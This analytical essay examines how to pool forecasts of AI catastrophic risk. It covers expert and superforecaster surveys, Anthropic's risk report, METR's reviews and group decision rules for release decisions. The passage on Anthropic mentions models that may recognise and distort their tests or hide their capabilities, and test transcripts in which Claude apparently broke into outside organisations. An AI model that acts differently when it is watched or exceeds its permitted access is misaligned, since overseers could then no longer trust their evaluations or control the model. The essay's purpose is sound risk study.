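If the weights are unrelated to the estimates, the covariance is zero and the weighted pool is the same as the plain average. Weighting the participants by their records would therefore have left the pooled risk roughly where it was. (Only roughly, because the weights might not be a linear function of the accuracy scores.)

Short-run forecasting skill could still be useful for long-run questions even if short-run accuracy and estimated extinction risk are uncorrelated. Suppose forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions all came close to the true extinction risk, while inaccurate ones erred equally in both directions. The correlation would be zero, but the accurate forecasters would agree with one another more closely. Even that agreement would be weak evidence of long-run skill, because forecasters can also agree by sharing a bias.

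The questions are another problem. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A record on such questions favours people who expect nothing unusual, and they would also score well on catastrophic risk every year until a catastrophe happened.

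### Noise, bias or worldview

If the gap between the groups came only from individual noise, it should have mostly disappeared in the medians. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the median total extinction risk was about twice the lower end among superforecasters and about three times among experts. In log-odds, these intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.18 and 0.28. The medians of 6% and 1% are 1.84 apart, more than five times the standard error of their difference, so something systematic must separate the groups.

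The mix of participants may explain part of the difference between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in the same discussion, about 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously.

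People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that people differ in their general view of how fragile the world is. That is a difference in priors. One of the priors may be badly wrong, but measuring how consistently people apply it can't show this.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the participants' continued disagreement would be puzzling if they had been careful Bayesians, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the chance of an embarrassing result grew more distant. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried others were.

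That would be a reason to discount the high estimates. The institute had also tested how well people could predict other participants' forecasts, as a possible early sign of long-run reliability. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates. It isn't obvious that this skill deserves weight, because someone can predict what others think and still share the majority's mistake.

On the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

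We could try to correct for this. On those four questions, the superforecasters' log-odds were on average about 1.2 below the experts'. Adding 1.2 to the log-odds of their extinction estimate would raise it from 0.38% to 1.3%, and would raise the equally weighted pool from 1.1% to 2.0%. Giving the experts four times the superforecasters' weight would change the pool by as much.

That correction wouldn't be safe, though, because the four questions all concern AI progress in the same few years, so their outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The result was also reversed for climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

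The form of the questions may also have caused an error shared by everyone in the tournament. When the researchers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. At these low probabilities, a factor of a million is 13.8 log-odds units, more than six times the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but how much smaller is unknown.

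### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. It doesn't report an extinction estimate, so it can't replace the 2022 medians, but it shows what has happened to the disagreement about AI progress.

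That disagreement has become small. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, the superforecasters' median year for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100, is 2047, while the experts' is 2050.

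The 2022 gap on extinction should have narrowed too if it came mainly from different expectations about AI progress, but it could be as wide as ever if it came from different views of how well the world copes with powerful technology. About 70% of superforecasters in the survey expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts, which hints at the second explanation. But someone can expect a positive effect and still see a serious risk of extinction, so settling this would require asking the 2022 question again.

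Asking the same people twice also gives a rough estimate of the noise in individual answers. After about nine months, 15% of the experts and superforecasters had raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% had lowered it by as much. If the changes were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 0.9. If none of the changes reflected real news and people answered afresh each time, the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. This is well above the gap between the groups, but the estimate comes from a question about AI's impact and may not apply to catastrophic risk.

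The two groups may still share a bias. Both were asked to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes (3.1 hours) for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to what both groups expected by the end of the year. Any weighted average of the two medians would fall between 3.4 and 3.5 hours, so changing the weights would have made little difference.

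### Anthropic's estimate of its own risk

Forecasters outside AI companies can't see most of the test results that a developer would use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of an insider's estimate. Its section on misalignment breaks the risk into separate claims, such as that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low".

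Words like these are hard to pool. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, their readings differ by 2.4 log-odds units, which is more than the gap between the experts and superforecasters on AI extinction. That difference would add noise to the pool even if Anthropic had made no error.

The claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four narrower ones. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest it is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each suggest it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether these findings together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are.

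Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is the probability someone starting from even odds would reach using that piece of evidence alone. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, their odds multiply and the combined risk is 1.1%. If all four are readings of the same evidence, averaging their log-odds gives 25%. The true figure is probably in between. A model that can tell when it is being tested could distort several of the findings at once, and Anthropic acknowledges as one of the report's limitations that test awareness may be more widespread than it believes.

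The other limitations are that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic thinks, that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All of these would most likely make the risk higher than Anthropic's estimate. Repeating the same assessment wouldn't average out these possible biases.

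A search for past incidents shows how bias in an estimate can go unnoticed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins at outside organisations but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for METR. Repeating the search might well have produced the same three cases and made the count look reliable. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious, so the original error turned out to be limited.

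The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after discovering that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. Its rating of misalignment risk also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. We can't measure how noisy Anthropic's judgement is from these two misalignment ratings, because the models changed between them.

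In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes many objections without changing its conclusions. This could be reasonable if the conclusions already allowed for the objections. But the estimate could also be stable because contrary evidence has too little effect on it, and then its stability would be a poor reason to give it more weight.

### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment risk estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a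 higher risk.

METR's agreement should not count as a second independent estimate. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a mistake in Anthropic's data could have misled them too. If a reviewer's error is the developer's error plus some of the reviewer's own, the reviewer's estimate should get no weight, as with B and C when their correlation was 0.5.

The reviewers' criticism is more useful for setting weights, because it bears on how large Anthropic's bias could be. If a developer's estimate has a noise standard deviation of 0.5, allowing for an unknown bias with standard deviation τ = 1 lowers its effective precision from 4 to 0.8. The review gives no figure for τ, but it is a reason not to treat τ as zero.

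METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long its agreement holds. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough, the next, more capable model needs a new estimate, even if Anthropic's safeguards and methods stay the same. Repeated agreement between METR and Anthropic on weaker models would be little evidence of their precision on stronger ones.

METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI could automate research and development, show what more access can add to a review. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that this risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. For the August report, METR saw a private version and extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"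 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR and Anthropic could therefore give the risk the same rating and still differ on whether the models had reached that threshold.

Access to more evidence doesn't remove the noise in an estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A developer therefore can't safely assume that its σ is small just because it has more data than anyone else.

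Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standardised claims outsiders could verify or disprove. Without such claims, nobody can build the record of errors that precision weights require. Publishing the underlying evidence would at least let others judge how much an estimate depends on a single test or assumption.

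Rivalry makes it difficult for AI developers to weight each other's risk estimates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about research acceleration, because it didn't want its confidential findings to speed up its rivals' work. Those rivals would have to decide how much weight to give Anthropic's estimate without seeing that evidence.

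## Group decision rules when the weights are in doubt

Developers who doubt one another's claims about precision still have to decide whether to release a system. The rules they can use differ in how much the group must know about each member. The table starts with the rule that requires the most knowledge.

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | What it resists best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | Every estimate and every σ | A risk estimate | Noise, if the σs are right |
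| Halfway weights | The same, with the σs only half trusted | A risk estimate | Moderate errors in the σs, and some bias |
| Plain average | Every estimate | A risk estimate | False claims of precision |
| Median | Every estimate | The middle estimate | One wildly wrong or exaggerated estimate |
| Majority vote | A yes or no from each developer | A decision | The same, without anyone revealing a figure |
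| Single decider | One developer's judgement, and a way to choose the developer | A decision | The unilateralist's curse |
| Consent of several | A yes or no from each, and a required number of approvals | A decision | Wrongful release |

The group should choose its rule before anyone states an estimate. Suppose A, B and C estimate the risk at 10%, 5% and 1%, and the threshold for holding back is 6%. Only inverse-variance weights favour holding back, since halfway weights give 5.5%. Developers who already knew the estimates would therefore argue for whichever rule suited them.

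### How large the errors are

The next table shows the root mean squared error, in log-odds, of each rule that produces an estimate, for developers with noise of 0.5, 1 and 2. The figures are only illustrative. If the true risk is 10%, an error of 0.5 gives an estimate of about 6% or 15%, and an error of 0.9 gives about 4% or 21%.

| Rule | Precisions known | C falsely claims 0.5 | A too low by 1 |
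|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Halfway weights | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Plain average | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Most precise developer alone | 0.50 | 0.50, or 2.00 if the group picks C | 1.12 |

Halfway weights are the best compromise among the four pools. Their error is within 0.2 of the best pool's in every column, while the plain average's error is 0.33 above the best when the precisions are known. But if C makes its false claim and A is also biased, the plain average does best, with an error of 0.83 compared with 0.92 for halfway weights.

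With three developers, halfway weights give each between a sixth and two thirds of the weight. If C claimed to be almost perfectly precise, inverse-variance weights would give C almost all the weight, for an error of 2, while halfway weights would limit the error to 1.35.

The median does better than the plain average in the first two columns, although neither uses information about precision. Precise estimates tend to fall in the middle, so the median is A's estimate 47% of the time, B's 37% and C's 17%. This is also why a moderate bias in A increases the median's error so much. The median protects better against extreme errors, because its error levels off at about 1.6 however biased A becomes. It does better than the plain average again once A's bias reaches about 4, enough to make a risk of 10% look like 0.2%.

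A group could also test its members' precision instead of relying on their claims about it. Martini and Sprenger describe Roger Cooke's 1991 method, which weights experts by how well they answer "seed questions" from their own field. An engineer assessing a nuclear plant might answer questions about its components and materials. For AI developers, models with planted flaws could serve as seed questions as well as a test for bias.

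Someone still has to judge which questions are relevant. Martini and Sprenger compare an economist and a political scientist who both forecast China's growth. Each could have an excellent record, and which record matters depends on whether economics or politics drives the outcome. Martini and Sprenger also warn that an interest group could choose a scale that favours the answer it wants. A developer that is good at finding security flaws would likewise prefer a test on finding them.

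### Majority votes among unequal judges

If an odd number of developers share the same action line, a majority favours release exactly when the median estimate is below it. Majority voting works well among equally noisy actors, as Bostrom and colleagues found. If five developers each have noise of 1 and the true risk is one log-odds unit above the line, a majority wrongly favours release 3.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a plain average.

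Majority voting can fail when the judges are unequal. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right if the best judge and at least one other are right, or if the best judge is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.

The group is right 79% of the time and would do better to follow the best judge.

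The best weights for such votes are again ln(p/(1 − p)), a rule that Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in 1982. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. If judges split over release, and if prior odds are even and errors are independent, the odds that the judges in favour are right equal the product of their p/(1 − p) values divided by the same product for the judges against. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the group should follow the side with the larger total weight.

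The best judge in the example has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each, so those two can't overrule the best judge even when they agree. Overruling the best judge would take six judges with a weight of 0.41, all in agreement.

Voting weights can be quite inaccurate without changing any decision. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses a group in which two voters are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%. If there are three weaker voters, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either stronger voter alone. Giving each stronger voter three times the weight of a weaker one raises this to 92.7%. The optimal ratio is 5.4 to one, but any ratio above 1.5 to one produces the same decisions.

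Short records are a more serious problem, because a judge who has been right five times out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so gets an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that when a group has to estimate accuracies, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. They analyse a cautious alternative that weights each judge by estimated accuracy minus one half. This works with very short records but can't make full use of one outstanding judge. If one judge is right 99% of the time and three others are each right 70% of the time, the cautious weights are 0.49 and 0.20, so the three can overrule the first. The optimal weights, 4.60 and 0.85, would not allow this.

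The group could instead start with a prior for each judge's accuracy. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, five correct answers out of five give a judge six-to-one odds of being right next time and a weight of 1.79. But developers have no such record for catastrophic risk, so the prior would largely determine the weights.

### How many developers should have to agree?

A group can also require more or fewer approvals than a majority. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares organisations that accept a project as soon as one member approves with committees that need k approvals out of n. Each member reports only a yes or a no. Requiring more approvals stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

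The table shows this for A, B and C. The dangerous system's true risk is one log-odds unit above the action line, and the acceptable system's is one unit below.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous system released | Acceptable system held back |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 0.1% |
| Two | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 43% |

Unanimity gives every developer a veto, which reverses the unilateralist's curse because a single developer who overestimates the risk can block a worthwhile action. Bostrom and colleagues call such blocking "spoiling" and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

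The best number of approvals to require depends on β, which Sah and Stiglitz define as the expected harm from accepting all the bad projects divided by the expected gain from accepting all the good ones. They prove that a simple majority is best if β is 1 and equally able members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one. A higher β can justify requiring more approvals.

With an action line of 6%, the dangerous system has a risk of 14.8% and the acceptable one 2.3%. Releasing the first does about 2.4 times as much harm as releasing the second does good, so β is 2.4 if the two kinds are equally common. For A, B and C, unanimity beats a majority only when β is above 6.7, which would require dangerous systems to be about 2.8 times as common as acceptable ones. For five developers who are each right 84% of the time, three approvals are enough until β reaches 5.3, and four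 until it reaches about 150. A high potential loss therefore doesn't by itself justify giving everyone a veto, especially since the action line already allows for that loss.

Noisy developers are especially poor choices to hold a veto. If only A and B had to approve, they would release the dangerous system 0.4% of the time and hold back the acceptable one 18% of the time. If C also had to approve, the group would release the dangerous system only 0.1% of the time but hold back the acceptable one 43% of the time. In a related result, Ben-Yashar (2024), in *Flexibility in committee size*, finds that when experts are divided among committees that decide unanimously, the more competent experts should tend to sit on the smaller committees.

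### Choosing a decider and an electorate

Bostrom and colleagues point out that even choosing the decider arbitrarily lifts the curse. Their example is a norm under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. If the tallest developer is equally likely to be A, B or C, the dangerous system is released 16% of the time, far less often than under naive action. The figure is 2.3% if A is the tallest and 31% if C is. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that such a norm would be widely accepted, and note that it does not protect against the decider's own errors.

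They suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where these would lift the curse. After two studies that some people thought could help in making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. National laws are less useful when an action affects the whole world, because the country with the most favourable view can still allow it. This could limit the plans for regulating AI that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published in July 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body. Such a body could decide for American developers, but other countries could still permit what it refused.

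Where no suitable institution exists, Bostrom and colleagues recommend creating a procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. AI companies have taken some steps in this direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development in September 2026. Later that month six US companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. But commercial pressure makes a pause harder for companies than it was for the microbiologists. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles.

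Bostrom and colleagues also propose a majority vote among everyone able to take the action, but they see problems with limiting the vote to that group. Some actors may be unable to act only because they judged the project harmful and stopped working on it, so excluding them favours the optimists. For example, a company that had refused to build a dangerous system would have no vote on its release. People affected by the decision may also have a moral claim to vote. But an actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably shouldn't have a vote, since it would influence what the others do without being bound by the result itself.

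### Incentives to misreport

When weight brings influence, developers have a reason to overstate their precision. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, explain that experts whose weights change with their results may not report honestly if they want more weight. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, tested this in a game where two advisers compete to guide a client towards a hidden reward. About 120 people each played one adviser, while a computer controlled the rival and the client. They expressed more confidence than their evidence justified, and more still when the client was ignoring them. They were most overconfident when they had recently outperformed the rival but the client still followed the rival. The same pattern appeared in 16 groups of three real players.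 In the main experiments, however, about a third of participants tended to become more confident when the client chose them.

A developer that thinks its rivals underrate it is in a similar position. *Do we advise as one likes?* describes a natural limit on such exaggeration. People trust confident advice more, but they withdraw that trust when confidence proves a poor guide to accuracy. This limit is weak for catastrophic risk, because the group may never find out who was right.

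Developers can also deliberately skew the estimate itself. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) mentions LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from banks' estimates of their borrowing costs. LIBOR was a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest figures, but manipulation charges against the banks still led to huge settlements.

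Trimming extreme estimates before averaging protects against exaggeration less than one might expect. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, quote Francis Galton's complaint that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". They prove that unless trimming leaves only the median, all participants but at most one will still report an extreme value in equilibrium. In their experiment with groups of five, people exaggerated about as much when the highest and lowest reports were dropped as when all reports counted. They reported more honestly when the group used the median, which doesn't reward exaggeration.

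When people exaggerate, a plain average of the log-odds can depend on the limits set on reports. Suppose A, B and C estimate the risk at 5%, 20% and 30%, and each wants the pooled risk to match their own estimate. If reports must lie between 0.1% and 50%, A reports 0.1%, B and C report 50%, and the pooled risk is 9.1%. If the lower limit is 0.01%, A can bring the pooled risk down to 5%, and the group releases the system. If the group uses the median instead, exaggerating doesn't help anyone, and the result is 20% with either limit.

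Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, proves that for uniformly distributed information, the average beats the median if the designer chooses the range of allowed reports optimally. But a group that doesn't know its members' precision is unlikely to know the optimal range either.

Halfway weights reduce both incentives but do not remove them. A false claim of 0.5 raises C's weight from 0.19 to 0.39, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 under inverse-variance weights. The plain average, the median and the majority vote do not use claims of precision. Giving the decision to the most precise developer creates the strongest incentive to claim precision.

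In principle, a group could reward honest reporting. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a method that rewards each forecaster for how much they improve the group's accuracy, so that reporting truthfully is always their best strategy. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) describes reports that also reveal how many observations each forecaster has seen, which gives the correct weights. Both methods need known outcomes, so neither would work for catastrophic risk itself. It would still be useful to ask how many independent tests are behind each estimate, because an outsider can check that number more easily than a claimed σ.

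### The defence of unilateral action

All these rules restrain individuals, and many people in history were right to ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their own principle of conformity might not have been good overall if people had always followed it, because much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do harm, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them.

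Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful unilateral actions, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, may simply be more memorable than failures. One failure was Thomas Austin's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm, but they became the country's most reviled pest. A wider electorate might also have supported Ellsberg's leak. Even if the unilateralist's curse has done good overall by offsetting excessive deference to authority, it could still be worth correcting where that deference is now weak. Bostrom and colleagues think this may be true of modern science, which rewards originality.

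The value of mavericks also depends on what happens when they are wrong. Armstrong points out that a market economy needs innovators to pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas will fail. Society can tolerate these failures because a failed business does limited damage. But Armstrong argues that the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care, since governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and regulate pollution. A dangerous AI release would be more like leaded petrol than a failed business. A group that wrongly holds back a good system can also release it later, after more tests, but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

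The objection is stronger against majority voting than against weighting by precision. If A estimates the risk at 1%, B at 10% and C at 12%, a majority vote blocks the release because B and C are above the action line of 6%. Inverse-variance weights give a pooled risk of 1.8%, and weights halfway between these and equal weights give 3.0%, so both would allow the release. A well-informed dissenter can therefore prevail without acting alone, if the others have good reason to believe that its estimate is as precise as it claims.
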